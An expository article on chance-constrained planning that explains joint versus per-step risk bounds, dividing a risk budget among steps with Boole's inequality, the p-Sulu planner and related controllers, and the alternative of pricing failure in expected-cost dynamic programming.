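# Limiting the total probability of failure across a sequence of decisions

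## Failure over many steps, and ways of limiting it

The people responsible for a system that acts under uncertainty often want to state beforehand how much risk of failure they will accept. A chance constraint sets a limit on the probability of failure and rules out every plan that exceeds it. NASA used a loose version for the two Mars Exploration Rovers, Spirit and Opportunity, in the last weeks of their flight to Mars in 2003 and 2004. Ground operators checked whether the probability of a safe landing was above a preset threshold, 91% for Spirit and 96% for Opportunity, which helped them decide whether to correct each spacecraft's course once more (Ono, Pavone and colleagues, 2014, *Chance-Constrained Dynamic Programming with Application to Risk-Aware Robotic Space Exploration*).

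*Mars Exploration Rovers Landing Dispersion Analysis* (Knocke, Wawrzyniak and colleagues) defines the quantity more exactly, as the probability of an "in-spec" landing, one within the limits of the flight system. The engineers multiplied the chance of landing on each type of terrain by the chance of an in-spec landing there, then added up the products. For Spirit, the chance of an in-spec landing was 97.6% on cratered plains, 89.4% on rougher etched ground and zero in areas classed as unsurvivable. A total at or above the threshold counted against a further manoeuvre, though it was only one of several factors. Spirit's total was 38% to 47% before its last manoeuvre, largely because an unsurvivable area began close to the middle of its likely landing zone, and 97% afterwards. Opportunity's went from a formal 0% to 99%. Both landed safely. The figures assumed that the spacecraft and its software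 would work as designed, so they left out the chance of a software fault, for instance.

### Small risks over many steps

Each rover landed only once, but most systems act many times. A risk that looks negligible for one action may be large over the whole sequence.

If an action fails once in 1,000 tries on average, and the tries are independent, the chance that 1,000 tries all succeed is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37%. That leaves a 63% chance of at least one failure. The chance of at least one failure is about 1% over ten tries, about 10% over a hundred, and more than 99% over 5,000. Keeping it to 1% over 1,000 tries requires an action that fails only about once in 100,000 tries.

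(Why 63% and not 100%, given 1,000 tries at one in 1,000? Because one failure is only the average. Some runs contain two or three failures, and 37% of them contain none.)

The 63% figure assumes that failures are independent, and the total risk can be very different if they are not, even when each action still has a one in 1,000 chance of failing. Suppose every failure comes from a faulty sensor, which the system has with probability one in 1,000 and which spoils every action if it is there. The total risk over 1,000 actions is then still one in 1,000. If instead every run of 1,000 actions contains exactly one failure, at a random step, the total risk is 100%.

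### A route past obstacles

The terms in this section come from a small planning problem by Ono and colleagues. A vehicle has to cross a map of 100 by 100 cells, from a start to a goal, and some blocks of cells are obstacles. It makes 50 moves. For each move it chooses a direction and a distance of up to six cells, and a random disturbance then pushes it somewhat off its target.

Each move is a *step*, and the number of steps, here 50, is the *horizon*. The *state* is the information about the present situation needed to choose the next move. Here it is just the vehicle's position, which the planner can observe exactly. *Failure* means being inside an obstacle at any step. The *cost* is the quantity the planner tries to keep low: 1 if the vehicle is not at the goal after the last move, plus a very small amount for distance travelled.

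A *policy* is a rule that gives the action to take in each situation. With a policy, a vehicle that drifts towards an obstacle can look up the action for its new position and steer away, which a fixed list of 50 moves would not allow. Some planners can't adjust in this way and must fix their decisions at the outset. In *Selected Recent Developments in Chance-Constrained Programming*, Charnes, Cooper and colleagues (1972) call such a decision a "zero-order" rule and distinguish it from rules that respond to what the planner has observed so far.

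The user can choose how much total risk of hitting an obstacle to accept. When Ono and colleagues allowed 10%, the planned path went through a narrow gap between obstacles because that route was shorter. At 1% and 0.1% it went through a wider gap, and at 0.01% it took an even longer route. They also planned paths on 100 maps with randomly placed obstacles. The average path length grew from 82.6 units at a 1% bound to 87.2 at 0.01%, so in this setting the extra safety made paths only about 6% longer, though lengths varied much more between maps than between bounds.

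### Joint and individual chance constraints

The number that the user chose in that example is the *risk bound*, written Δ: the highest total probability of failure that the user accepts for the sequence. The requirement that goes with it is a *joint chance constraint*. In words, the probability of any failure over the whole sequence must stay at or below Δ. In symbols, write x₀ for the starting state, x_k for the state after step k, X_k for the set of states that do not count as failure at that step, and N for the horizon. The requirement is then

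$$\Pr(x_1 \in X_1 \text{ and } x_2 \in X_2 \text{ and } \dots \text{ and } x_N \in X_N \mid x_0) \ge 1-\Delta.$$

The planner looks for the policy with the lowest expected cost among those that satisfy this condition. With μ for the policy, g_k for the cost of a step and g_N for the cost of the final state, the whole task is to minimise

$$E\Big[g_N(x_N) + \sum_{k=0}^{N-1} g_k(x_k, \mu_k(x_k))\Big]$$

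subject to the joint chance constraint.

An *individual chance constraint* limits the probability of failure at one step, or of breaking one condition. A planner who uses only constraints of this type has N separate requirements,

$$\Pr(x_k \in X_k \mid x_0) \ge 1-\delta_k, \qquad k = 1, \dots, N,$$

where δ_k is the limit for step k. The word "and" has gone, and that is the whole difference.

A joint constraint can cover conditions of different kinds. In their review *Data-driven Decision Making with Probabilistic Guarantees (Part I)*, Geng and Xie (2019) write it for any list of conditions that must hold at the same time. Kuwata, Pavone and Balaram's *A Risk-Constrained Multi-Stage Decision Making Approach* applies a single user-set bound on the probability of mission failure to four decision stages, which span a planned Mars rover's landing and its drive across the surface. The planner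 can then weigh a riskier landing near the scientific targets against a safer one that leaves more driving.

If a joint constraint limits the total probability of failure to Δ, no single step can carry more than Δ, but limiting each step to Δ does not limit the total to Δ. Over 1,000 actions, a limit of one in 1,000 on each is compatible with a total of 0.1%, 63% or 100%, as above, depending on how the failures depend on one another. Doubling the horizon usually raises the total risk, even though the limit on each step stays the same. To derive a limit on the total from limits on the steps, the planner needs something more, such as Boole's inequality (the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities).

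Van Ackooij, Henrion and colleagues (2009), in *On probabilistic constraints induced by rectangular sets and multivariate normal distributions*, show the difference on a hydropower problem. Two connected reservoirs with random inflow feed three turbines. The operator fixes a release schedule for 32 intervals of 15 minutes, over which the price of electricity varies, and has to keep the water in both reservoirs between a lower and an upper level. They computed one schedule under individual constraints, which required each level limit to hold with probability 90% at each interval, and another under a joint constraint, which required all the limits to hold throughout with probability 90%. They then tested the schedules on 100 simulated inflows.

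The schedule with individual constraints roughly met its required probability in each interval, but in the smaller reservoir at least one simulated level breached the limits in every interval. If breaches under this schedule had been independent, with a 10% chance in each interval, only about 3% of runs would have stayed within the limits throughout. The true share should be higher, because water carries over between intervals and breaches probably cluster, but the individual constraints do not determine how much higher. The joint schedule performed well over the whole period. The same experiment also shows that a risk bound chosen arbitrarily may be impossible to meet. When the planners ignored profit and looked for the safest schedule available, it reached a 95% probability of staying within the limits, so no schedule could have met a 99% requirement.

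*Joint Chance Constrained Programming for Hydro Reservoir Management* is a later study of a realistic river valley by van Ackooij, Henrion and colleagues. They again found that individual constraints gave "insufficient robustness", and they add that hydropower planners often use them anyway. The logical point does not depend on this evidence, which comes from one group and one kind of problem. The size of the gap will differ elsewhere.

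People use individual constraints mostly because they are easier. In the reservoir problem they reduce to a linear programme, which standard software solves quickly. A joint constraint requires calculating the probability that many conditions hold together. Geng and Xie note that this is NP-hard in general, which means that no known method stays fast on all cases as the problem grows. Limits on single steps are also reasonable where a breach is brief and the system carries on afterwards. A user may then care mainly about how often breaches happen, and per-step limits do control the expected number. This argument is much weaker for a rover, which cannot continue after driving into a crater.

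### Where the idea came from

According to Charnes and colleagues, chance constraints began with a planning model that Charnes, Cooper and Symonds built for Standard Oil of New Jersey, which had to schedule the manufacture, storage and distribution of heating oil when demand depended on the weather. They first treated the problem as a game against nature, in which the planner prepares for the worst an opponent could do, but this suited the weather badly because it credited nature with "clairvoyant malevolence". The company's policy was to meet all demand, but it had fallen short several times, and some conceivable winters would have made meeting all demand impossible. The modellers therefore expressed the policy as a rule that had to hold with a specified high probability.

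Geng and Xie date the first chance-constrained programme to a 1958 paper. Charnes and Cooper gave the general statement in *Chance-Constrained Programming* (1959), which already presents the subject as planning over time, with decision rules applied in sequence. Miller and Wagner's *Chance Constrained Programming with Joint Constraints* (1965) then considered problems that restrict the joint probability of several random events.

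### Three views and four questions

There are three main views on how to limit failure over a sequence of decisions. The first keeps the joint chance constraint, which caps the total probability of failure at Δ, and divides that cap among the steps. Ono and colleagues favour this approach because the people who pay for a space mission usually want an explicit limit on the probability of failure. The second adds a fixed penalty for failure to the other costs and minimises the expected total. This approach has long had support. *Decision Problems Under Risk and Chance Constrained Programming* compared chance constraints with a method that includes the cost of correcting a shortfall, and judged chance-constrained programming "seriously deficient as a modeling technique". The third limits the conditional value at risk, the average loss in a stated worst fraction of cases, because a probability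 of failure alone does not account for how bad the failure is. The views differ over whether a cap is anything more than a penalty chosen indirectly, how much performance a planner loses by dividing the cap among steps, whether a risk budget that made sense at the start still makes sense halfway through, and whether anyone knows the probabilities well enough to divide them.

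## First view: cap the total probability of failure and divide it among the steps

A cap lets the people who bear a risk decide how much of it to accept. *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (Ono, Williams and Blackmore, 2013) describes a small automated aircraft that flies passengers from Provincetown to Bedford, Massachusetts, with a few minutes over a scenic area on the way. It has to avoid a no-fly zone and a storm, but turbulence pushes it off course and nobody knows exactly where the storm will be. A strong gust could always push the aircraft into the storm, so passengers who want to fly can't demand zero risk and can only say how much they accept.

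Someone has to choose that number, because a planner that only minimizes something such as path length will take large risks. The shortest path around an obstacle runs along its edge, where a slight disturbance can push the vehicle into it. On one simulated problem, an earlier planner called Sulu, which ignores disturbances, produced a path with a 94.1% probability of hitting an obstacle. Keeping further away lowers the risk but makes the path longer. Ono and colleagues argue that users "should be able to specify their bounds on risk", and that the planner must then guarantee that the system stays within them.

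A probability is a convenient form for this instruction because the passengers don't need to know how many metres of clearance the aircraft should keep or how much money a crash would cost. An engineer can also test the finished plan against that probability by simulation. For similar reasons, Ono, Pavone and colleagues favour a cap for space missions.

Users can also set separate bounds for different kinds of failure. In the example flight plan, the passengers accept a 1% chance of missing the scenic area or the destination, but only a 0.0001% chance of entering the storm or the no-fly zone. This partly answers the complaint that a probability of failure doesn't reflect how bad the failure is. Separate bounds work only if the user can sort the failures into a few classes beforehand.

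### Dividing the risk bound

The planner now has to find a plan with a low objective value whose total probability of failure is at most Δ. That total is hard to calculate directly, but the probability of failure at a single step is much easier to calculate, and Boole's inequality guarantees that the total is no more than the sum of these single-step probabilities.

Write F_k for the event that the system fails at step k. Suppose that the planner keeps the probability of F_k at or below a risk share δ_k, and that the shares sum to at most Δ. Then

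$$\Pr(F_1 \text{ or } F_2 \text{ or } \dots \text{ or } F_N) \;\le\; \sum_{k=1}^{N}\Pr(F_k) \;\le\; \sum_{k=1}^{N}\delta_k \;\le\; \Delta.$$

The left-hand side is the probability of any failure over the sequence, so the joint chance constraint holds.

To see why Boole's inequality is true, suppose we run the system a million times and count both the runs with at least one failed step and the total number of failed steps. A run that fails at three steps adds one to the first count and three to the second, and a run without failures adds nothing to either, so the first count can never exceed the second. Dividing both by a million gives, up to sampling error, the probability that at least one step fails and the sum of the steps' individual failure probabilities.

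This argument does not depend on how the failures are related. In the earlier example of 1,000 actions, now with a risk bound of 1%, each action gets an equal share of 0.001%. The total risk is 0.001% if one faulty sensor causes every failure, 0.995% if the failures are independent, and exactly 1% if no run ever contains more than one failure, so the bound holds in all three cases. This is useful in practice because an engineer may have a reasonable estimate of the risk at each step but almost no idea how the risks are connected.

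Keeping each step's risk within its share, with shares that sum to Δ, is enough to satisfy the joint constraint. But some plans satisfy it even though their risks at single steps sum to more than Δ, and a planner that relies on Boole's inequality will reject them. This conservatism is small when failures at different steps rarely occur together and can be large when they usually do.

The inequality also doesn't require the shares to be equal. Ono and colleagues note that planning methods from 2006 already used it, but gave every condition the same share. They instead treat the risk bound as a limited resource that the planner should use where it brings the largest saving.

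Their example is a racing car that must reach the goal as fast as possible with at most a 0.1% chance of hitting a wall. A driver could keep the same distance from the wall all the way round. A better driver goes close to the wall at the corner, where this shortens the path, and stays well away from it on the straight, where going close would gain nothing. Both drivers can have the same total risk, but the second finishes sooner.

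### From a risk share to a safety margin

For a planner to use a risk share, it has to turn the share into a distance. Suppose that the vehicle must stay on one side of a straight wall. Its actual position differs from the planned one by a random error, and the part of that error that points towards the wall has a Gaussian distribution (the bell curve) with mean zero and standard deviation σ_k at step k. Write z(δ) for the value that a standard Gaussian variable exceeds with probability δ. Then the following two requirements are equivalent:

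$$\Pr(h^\top x_k \le g) \ge 1-\delta_k \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad h^\top \bar{x}_k \le g - \sigma_k\, z(\delta_k).$$

Here x_k is the actual position, x̄_k is the planned position, h is the direction towards the wall, and g is the wall's location. The requirement on the right contains no probability. To meet it, the planner treats the wall as z(δ_k) standard deviations closer than it is, then plans as if there were no disturbances. This is exact for a single straight wall and a Gaussian error, so any approximation comes from using Boole's inequality to combine the steps.

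If a ten-step plan has a total risk bound of 1%, with one wall at each step and the same standard deviation throughout, equal shares are 0.1% each, and each step needs a margin of 3.09 standard deviations. If one step is at a tight corner, the planner can give it 0.9% and divide the remaining 0.1% among the other nine, which get about 0.011% each. The margin at the corner then falls to 2.37 standard deviations, and the margin at the other steps rises to about 3.69. If the standard deviation is one metre, the vehicle can pass 72 centimetres closer to the wall at the corner, but it must stay 60 centimetres further away at the other steps.

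If clearance were equally valuable at every step, unequal shares would be worse than equal ones, because the ten margins would add up to 35.6 metres instead of 30.9. Equal shares always give the smallest sum when the standard deviations are equal, because each extra bit of risk reduces the margin by less than the bit before. But if the track is wide everywhere except at the corner, the vehicle has room for the extra 60 centimetres and the larger margins do no harm. So the gain from unequal shares depends on how much the steps differ.

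Margins also grow quite slowly with the number of steps, so very long sequences are less of a problem for this method than one might expect. If a 1% bound is divided equally, each step needs a margin of 3.09 standard deviations for ten steps, 4.26 for 1,000 and 5.20 for 100,000. The growth is slow because the tails of the Gaussian curve become thin very fast. If large errors are more common than under a Gaussian, the margins have to be much bigger.

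The standard deviation also usually changes from step to step. If each step adds an independent disturbance of the same size and nothing corrects the vehicle's course, the standard deviation grows with the square root of the number of steps. The same risk share then requires twice the margin at step 40 as at step 10. Ono and colleagues slow this growth by adding a feedback correction proportional to the vehicle's distance from its planned position. The planner fixes the correction rule in advance, so it can still calculate the standard deviation at each step.

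With feedback, a large error may require a stronger correction than the engine or rudder can deliver, and the error then no longer has a Gaussian distribution. The planner treats a correction beyond these limits as another kind of failure and gives it shares of the same risk bound. This works because the real vehicle moves exactly like an ideal one with unlimited controls in any run where the controls stay within their limits, and the Gaussian formula is correct for the ideal vehicle. So if the ideal vehicle avoids both the walls and the control limits with probability 1−Δ, the real vehicle avoids the walls with at least that probability.

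### Iterative Risk Allocation

Good shares are hard to choose in advance because the planner needs a path to determine which steps need a large share, but it needs shares to compute a path. In *An Efficient Motion Planning Algorithm for Stochastic Dynamic Systems*, Ono and Williams (2008) separate the two problems with a method called Iterative Risk Allocation. A lower stage computes the best plan for a given set of shares, and an upper stage adjusts the shares.

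1. Give every step an equal share, Δ/N, and compute the cheapest plan that respects the resulting margins.
2. Calculate the probability of failure that this plan has at each step. Where the plan runs right up to the margin, the probability equals the share, and a larger share might make the plan cheaper. Elsewhere the plan stays further away than the margin requires, and the probability is below the share.
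3. Reduce the shares that the plan does not use up, but never below the probability of failure that the plan has at that step. Divide the freed risk among the steps where the plan runs up to the margin. The shares still sum to Δ.
4. Compute the cheapest plan for the new shares. Go back to step 2, and stop when the cost no longer falls noticeably or there is no unused risk left to move.

In the ten-step example, suppose the first plan runs up to the margin only at the corner and stays at least five standard deviations from the wall everywhere else. At that distance the probability of failure is under one in three million, so the other nine steps use almost none of their 0.1% shares. If the planner moves half of the unused risk to the corner in each round, the first round lowers the nine shares to about 0.05% each and raises the corner's share to 0.55%, which cuts its margin from 3.09 to 2.54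 standard deviations. The corner's share rises to about 0.78% after the second round and about 0.89% after the third, when its margin is 2.37 standard deviations.

(Why take only half? If the planner took everything, the new margins would touch the old path at all the other steps. The planner might then find that every step was up against its margin, and stop, although a better allocation existed.)

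The cost can't rise from one round to the next, because the old plan is still allowed. At the steps that lost some of their share, the new share is no lower than the old plan's probability of failure, and at the steps that gained, the requirement is easier to meet. The planner minimizes cost over a set of plans that includes the old one, so the new plan's cost is no higher. Every plan along the way also satisfies the risk bound, so a user who runs out of time can stop after any round and use the latest plan.

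This does not prove that the method finds the best possible allocation, and Ono and Williams acknowledge a small loss of optimality. They tested the algorithm on a planning problem in which an autonomous underwater vehicle had to choose its depth over time under a limit on the probability of failure. They report that it needed substantially less computation than earlier methods and produced plans substantially closer to the best one. These results come from a single application, tested by the method's inventors.

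### When the best allocation is easy to find

When the combined problem is convex, the planner can choose the path and the shares at once instead of alternating between them. In a convex problem, if no small change improves a plan, no large change does either, so the solver can't get stuck at a second-best answer. Standard software solves such problems quickly.

Ono and Williams describe the choice of shares as non-convex in general, but Ono and colleagues later give conditions under which the whole problem is convex. The next state must be a linear function of the present state and the control input, plus a Gaussian disturbance of known size. The feedback rule must be fixed. The cost must be convex, as fuel use and path length typically are. The safe region must have only straight walls and no obstacles inside it. The risk bound must be at most 50%, which hardly restricts the method because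 few users would accept a higher risk.

The limit of 50% comes from the margin formula. Below that level, each extra bit of risk shrinks the margin by less than the bit before. Raising a share from 0.1% to 0.2% cuts the margin by 0.21 standard deviations, while raising it from 0.8% to 0.9% cuts it by only 0.04. When two acceptable combinations of path and shares are averaged, the new path's distance from the wall is the average of the two original distances, and the average share needs a margin no larger than that. The average is therefore acceptable too, so the set of acceptable plans is convex. Above 50%, each extra bit of risk shrinks the margin by more than the bit before, and the argument fails.

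### Obstacles

To stay inside a room, a vehicle must satisfy several conditions at once, such as being to the right of one wall and to the left of another. To avoid a rectangular obstacle, it needs to satisfy only one of four conditions, which are being to the left of the obstacle, to the right, above or below. This makes the problem nonconvex, because a path round the left side and a path round the right side may both be safe while their average goes through the obstacle.

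Ono and colleagues handle this either-or condition with a method they call risk selection. For each step, the planner picks one side of the obstacle and keeps the vehicle on that side with probability at least 1−δ_k. The vehicle then avoids the obstacle with at least that probability, because the probability that at least one of several conditions holds can't be lower than the probability that a particular one holds. The risk shares add up over steps but not over sides, because the vehicle only needs to be on one side to avoid the obstacle. The method is slightly too cautious near the obstacle's corners. If the vehicle is supposed to be on the left and drifts to a point above the obstacle, it is safe, but the planner counts this as a failure.

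Once the planner has picked a side for every step, only "and" conditions remain, and the problem is convex again. But with one rectangular obstacle and ten steps, there are 4^10, or 1,048,576, possible combinations of sides, and each one is a separate planning problem.

The planner uses branch and bound to avoid solving the problem for most combinations of sides. It builds up the combinations as a tree, adding one choice of side at each level. At each branch it solves an easier problem that leaves out the conditions from choices not yet made. Leaving out conditions can't raise the minimum value of the objective, so the easier problem's minimum is a lower limit for every plan further along the branch. If that limit is already above the objective value of the best complete plan so far, the planner drops the whole branch.

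To compute the lower limits quickly, the planner gives every condition the entire risk bound Δ. This isn't a valid allocation, because the shares sum to far more than Δ. But it makes every margin too small, so the resulting cost can't be higher than the true one. It also fixes the margins, which leaves a linear problem whenever the cost is linear. At the end of each surviving branch, the planner solves the problem with shares that sum to Δ. The final plan is therefore the best available under risk allocation and risk selection, though not necessarily under the original joint constraint.

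The complete system, the Probabilistic Sulu planner (p-Sulu), chooses the timing of events as well as the path, and searches over timings with a second layer of branch and bound. In a small example, the planner minimizes an objective function for a vehicle that must pass through a region A and then reach a goal B without hitting an obstacle. With A at step 2, the minimum is 10 if the vehicle reaches B at step 4 and 8 if it reaches B at step 5. With A at step 3, the minimum for reaching A is 9 even with the goal and the obstacle left out. This is already more than 8, so the planner can skip every plan that reaches A at step 3.

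### How p-Sulu performed

Ono and colleagues compared equal and optimised shares on 100 simulated problems, each with ten steps, a risk bound of 1% and a square obstacle in a random position. With equal shares, the objective being minimised averaged 0.726. Optimising the shares lowered the average by 7% to 8%, to 0.672 for a fixed sequence of controls and 0.666 with feedback, and the optimised plan had a lower value in all 100 problems. Optimising also took much longer to compute, an average of 25 seconds without feedback and 55 with it, compared with 0.4 seconds for equal shares.

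In another problem, a vehicle had to cross a room in at most five seconds, either through a narrow passage or by a longer way round an obstacle. With a bound of 10% on the risk of a collision, the planner chose the passage, with an objective value of 1.21 (lower is better). With 1% it chose the detour, with a value of 3.64, and with 0.1% it chose the same detour with wider margins, with a value of 3.84. The computations took between 13 and 85 seconds. The first tenfold tightening of the bound tripled the objective value and the second raised it by 5%, so the effect of a stricter bound depends heavily on whether it rules out a route.

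The test with the passenger aircraft was larger and consisted of three flights from Provincetown to Hanscom Field in Bedford. Each flight had to take 13 to 15 minutes, avoid three no-fly zones, and pass over either a scenic region or two regions where people often see whales. A disturbance with a standard deviation of 100 metres affected the aircraft's position at every one-minute step. The user accepted a 10% risk of missing the right runway at either end, a 10% risk of missing the sights, and a 0.01% risk of entering a no-fly zone.

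The planner also handled a simulated approach by the H-II Transfer Vehicle, an unmanned Japanese cargo spacecraft, to the International Space Station. The spacecraft starts five kilometres behind the station, moves to a point 500 metres below it, and then climbs in stages until it is close enough for the station's robotic arm to grab it. The simulation had 40 steps of two minutes each. The planner had to keep the chance of missing any of the target areas on the way within 0.5%. A separate bound, also 0.5%, applied to the chance of leaving the cone in which the spacecraft's laser can measure its distance from the station. The researchers chose the risk bounds and time limits themselves, and took only the sequence of manoeuvres from the real mission.

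The costs below are for Sulu, which ignores disturbances, and for p-Sulu. The aircraft's cost is roughly proportional to its fuel use, and the spacecraft's cost is its total change in speed, which determines its fuel use.

| Simulated task | Cost, Sulu | Cost, p-Sulu | Increase | Computing time, p-Sulu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenic flight, first pair of runways | 24.2 | 27.5 | 13.6% | 60 seconds |
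| Scenic flight, second pair of runways | 21.0 | 23.7 | 12.9% | 390 seconds |
| Whale-watching flight | 20.0 | 22.3 | 11.5% | 198 seconds |
| Approach to the space station | 7.30 m/s | 7.32 m/s | 0.3% | 11 seconds |

Sulu's plans had lower objective values than p-Sulu's but were too risky to use. Its flights had a 23% to 37% chance of entering a no-fly zone and almost always missed a runway, and its spacecraft was practically certain to miss a target area. All of p-Sulu's plans stayed within their limits on the probability of failure. The risk of entering a no-fly zone was below 0.003% on every flight, and the spacecraft's two failure probabilities were 0.24% and 0.29%.

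These tests support the central claim that a planner can take a stated limit on the probability of failure and return a reasonably efficient plan that keeps within it. But the failure probabilities come from simulations whose disturbances follow the planner's own Gaussian model. The results therefore confirm that the mathematics and software work, but provide little evidence about a real aircraft in weather that the model describes badly.

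The spacecraft test also simulated a standard approach path, which needed a change in speed of 8.73 metres per second and had a probability of failure below one in a million on both counts. The p-Sulu plan needed 16% less, saving about 12 kilograms of fuel, but its probability of failure was a few in a thousand. This may be acceptable, since leaving the laser's cone does not mean hitting the station. However, a chance constraint does not penalise risk below the bound, so the planner will accept that risk for any saving, however small. A user who sets the bound at 0.5% because it sounds strict may get a plan that is much riskier than the one it replaces.

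Computing time grew exponentially with the number of obstacles in tests that used at most three. The basic method checks the vehicle's position only at each time step, so a path can cut across the corner of an obstacle between steps, though extra margins can prevent this. A planner that needs several minutes is suitable before take-off but not in flight, where storms move and the risks change.

### Choosing shares and feedback together

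*Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection* (Marques Barbosa and Löfberg, 2026) continues the work on faster planning. Its controller plans several steps ahead, carries out only the first, and then plans again from where the system ends up. Each time it plans, it chooses both the risk shares and the feedback rule, whereas p-Sulu keeps the feedback rule fixed.

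The feedback rule affects the size of each margin, which is z(δ) times the standard deviation of the vehicle's position. The risk share determines z(δ), and the standard deviation depends on how strongly the controller corrects errors. Stronger corrections keep the vehicle closer to its planned path and allow smaller margins, but they use more energy and are more likely to exceed the limits of the controls. The best strength can change as the vehicle moves, so a rule fixed beforehand may work poorly at some points along the way.

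Choosing both numbers freely makes the problem non-convex, even when the share stays well below 50%. Earlier methods, including Iterative Risk Allocation, therefore alternate between two stages, improving one set of decisions while holding the other fixed. Marques Barbosa and Löfberg object that this is not guaranteed to converge, even to a plan that is the best among similar ones. Costs that never rise must level off, but this does not fully answer the objection, because they can level off at a plan that would improve if the shares and the feedback changed together.

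The method instead restricts the controller to a list of 125 feedback rules, computed in advance, from which it picks one each time it plans. For any single rule, the standard deviations are known, and only the shares and the planned controls remain to be chosen. The method puts the whole list into one problem, with a yes-or-no variable for each rule, and a branch-and-bound solver can then discard most of the list. This avoids solving the problem separately for all 125 rules and keeping the best answer. The Gaussian margin formula is replaced with a conservative approximation that commercial solvers can handle. There are three versions of this approximation, which rewrite the formula in terms of its inverse, its square root or its logarithm.

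They tested the method on a simulated vehicle that had to reach a target area without leaving a larger safe region. The controller planned ten steps ahead and capped the total risk of leaving the region at 15%. In a second test, the same cap also covered the risk of hitting an obstacle. Without an obstacle, the three versions averaged between 0.31 and 0.73 seconds per plan, and trying all 125 rules took 1.4 seconds. With one obstacle, the fastest version took 0.35 seconds and the slowest 9.2, compared with 224 seconds for trying every rule. These averages come from a single simulated run in each test, with five or six plans per run, so the exact ratios are unreliable. But the advantage with an obstacle is so large that a different run is unlikely to reverse it.

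It is less clear whether this is fast enough to use while the vehicle is moving. The simulated vehicle's equations correspond to steps of 0.1 time units. If the unit is a second, even the fastest version needs about 0.3 seconds to plan each 0.1-second step.

The test also shows that weaker feedback can, surprisingly, require more control effort. Of the four rules examined closely, one made the weakest corrections in every respect, yet it required the most effort of all the rules it was compared with. It did so little to reduce errors that the planned path had to compensate with larger control inputs from the start.

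The controller's objective includes a penalty on the risk shares, which applies even when the total risk is below the bound. The user sets the penalty rate. Under the same 15% bound, the vehicle passed close to the obstacle at a low rate and took a longer way round at a rate ten times higher. This avoids the problem in the spacecraft test, where the planner gave up a lot of safety for a modest saving, but the user has to choose a penalty rate as well as a risk limit.

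The guarantee is narrower than p-Sulu's. The 15% bound excludes the control limits and the target area, where each condition has its own fixed risk of 1%. It also applies to only one ten-step plan at a time. The 15% resets whenever the controller replans, so it does not limit the probability of failure over the whole journey. Marques Barbosa and Löfberg also leave open whether the controller can always find another acceptable plan after carrying out the first step of the last one.

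## Second view: put a price on failure and minimise expected cost

A planner with a 1% cap will raise its risk to 0.99% to save a litre of fuel, but it will refuse a risk of 1.01% that saves half the tank. People who favour a penalty think that neither choice makes much sense. They would give failure a fixed cost K, add it to the other costs, and have the planner minimise the expected total:

$$E[\text{other costs}] + K \cdot \Pr(\text{failure}).$$

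If K is 100, each percentage point of risk adds 1 to the expected cost. The planner accepts an extra percentage point only when that reduces other costs by more than 1, whether the risk so far is 0.1% or 10%.

In the simulated approach to the space station, the capped planner accepted a combined risk of failure of about 0.5% to save 12 kilograms of fuel. If failure carries a penalty instead, that trade is worthwhile only when the penalty is less than about 2,300 kilograms of fuel, and the operator has to decide whether it should be that low.

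### Failure as one outcome among others

The theoretical case for penalties comes from expected-utility theory, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern formalised in the 1940s. They considered a person who can rank all gambles consistently and who treats no outcome as so bad that even the tiniest chance of it outweighs everything else. The person's choices must also satisfy a third condition, independence, which is explained below. They proved that one can then give every outcome a number, its utility, such that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. Failure's utility may be very low, but it is finite.

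The theory also suggests a way to find the penalty. Ask the user to compare a certain cost of 10 with a gamble that costs nothing but fails with probability p, and vary p until the user doesn't care which one they get. If that happens at 10%, failure is as bad as a cost of 100. (This assumes that the user treats the ordinary costs as simply additive, so that a cost of 20 is exactly twice as bad as a cost of 10.)

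Independence means that mixing the same third possibility into two gambles should not change which one is preferred. A cap on the probability of failure violates this. Suppose a vehicle can take a short route, which costs 0 and fails 4% of the time, or a long route, which costs 10 and never fails. With a 5% cap, both routes are acceptable, so the planner takes the short one. Now suppose a coin toss decides whether the vehicle makes this trip or a different one, which has an 8% chance of failure whatever the planner does. Before the toss, the total risk is 6% with the short route and 4% with the long one. The cap now rules out the short route, although neither route has changed. A planner that instead assigns a penalty of 100 to failure prefers the short route in both cases.

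Someone who favours caps could answer that risk in one place should leave less room for risk in another, because the aim is to limit the total. That aim is reasonable, but violating independence has a consequence for the value of information that is harder to accept.

### Planning backwards from the end

A penalty also makes planning easier. The expected total is a sum over steps, so the planner can use dynamic programming, a method that the mathematician Richard Bellman developed in the 1950s. The planner starts at the last step. For every state that the system could be in, it finds the best action and the expected cost of finishing from there. Then it moves back one step. For each state and action, it adds the immediate cost to the average of the finishing costs that it has just calculated, weighted by how probable each next state is, and keeps the action with the lowest sum. When it gets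 back to the first step, it has the best action for every state at every step, which is an optimal policy. In symbols, with J_k(x) for the lowest expected cost of finishing from state x at step k and u for the action,

$$J_k(x) = \min_u \big\{\, g_k(x,u) + E[\,J_{k+1}(x_{k+1}) \mid x, u\,] \,\big\}, \qquad J_N(x) = g_N(x).$$

If failure ends the sequence, the planner sets J to K in every failed state, so it charges the penalty exactly once.

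For example, a rover has two drives left, and failure carries a penalty of 100. From a good position, the last drive is safe and costs 2. From a bad position, the rover can take a rocky shortcut, which costs nothing but fails 5% of the time, or a detour, which costs 8. The shortcut has an expected cost of 5, so the planner chooses it and records 5 as the value of the bad position. The first drive can be quick, costing 1 and ending in either position with equal probability, or careful, costing 3 and always ending in the good position. The expected total cost is 1 + 1 + 2.5 = 4.5 for the quick drive and 3 + 2 = 5 for the careful one, so the planner chooses the quick drive. On the obstacle map from the first section, with 10,000 cells and 50 moves, this method needs about 500,000 such comparisons, a tiny fraction of the number of possible policies.

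Now suppose the user caps the rover's total risk at 2% instead. The planner can no longer decide whether to take the shortcut by looking only at the bad position. A 5% risk there adds 2.5 percentage points to the total risk if the rover gets there half the time, but only 0.5 if it gets there one time in ten. So the right choice at the second drive depends on the first drive, which the planner hasn't chosen yet. More generally, Ono and colleagues explain that earlier dynamic programming methods could handle a constraint only if it was an expected sum over steps, like the cost, and a joint chance constraint does not have that form.

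### Always a plan, and one rate

A cap can leave the planner with no acceptable action, as a 99% requirement would have in the reservoir problem. This can also happen partway through a sequence. If a gust pushes an aircraft to a place from which every route has at least a 10% risk, a planner with a 1% cap has no acceptable route, and its designers need a separate rule for such cases. A planner with a penalty for failure chooses the best remaining option.

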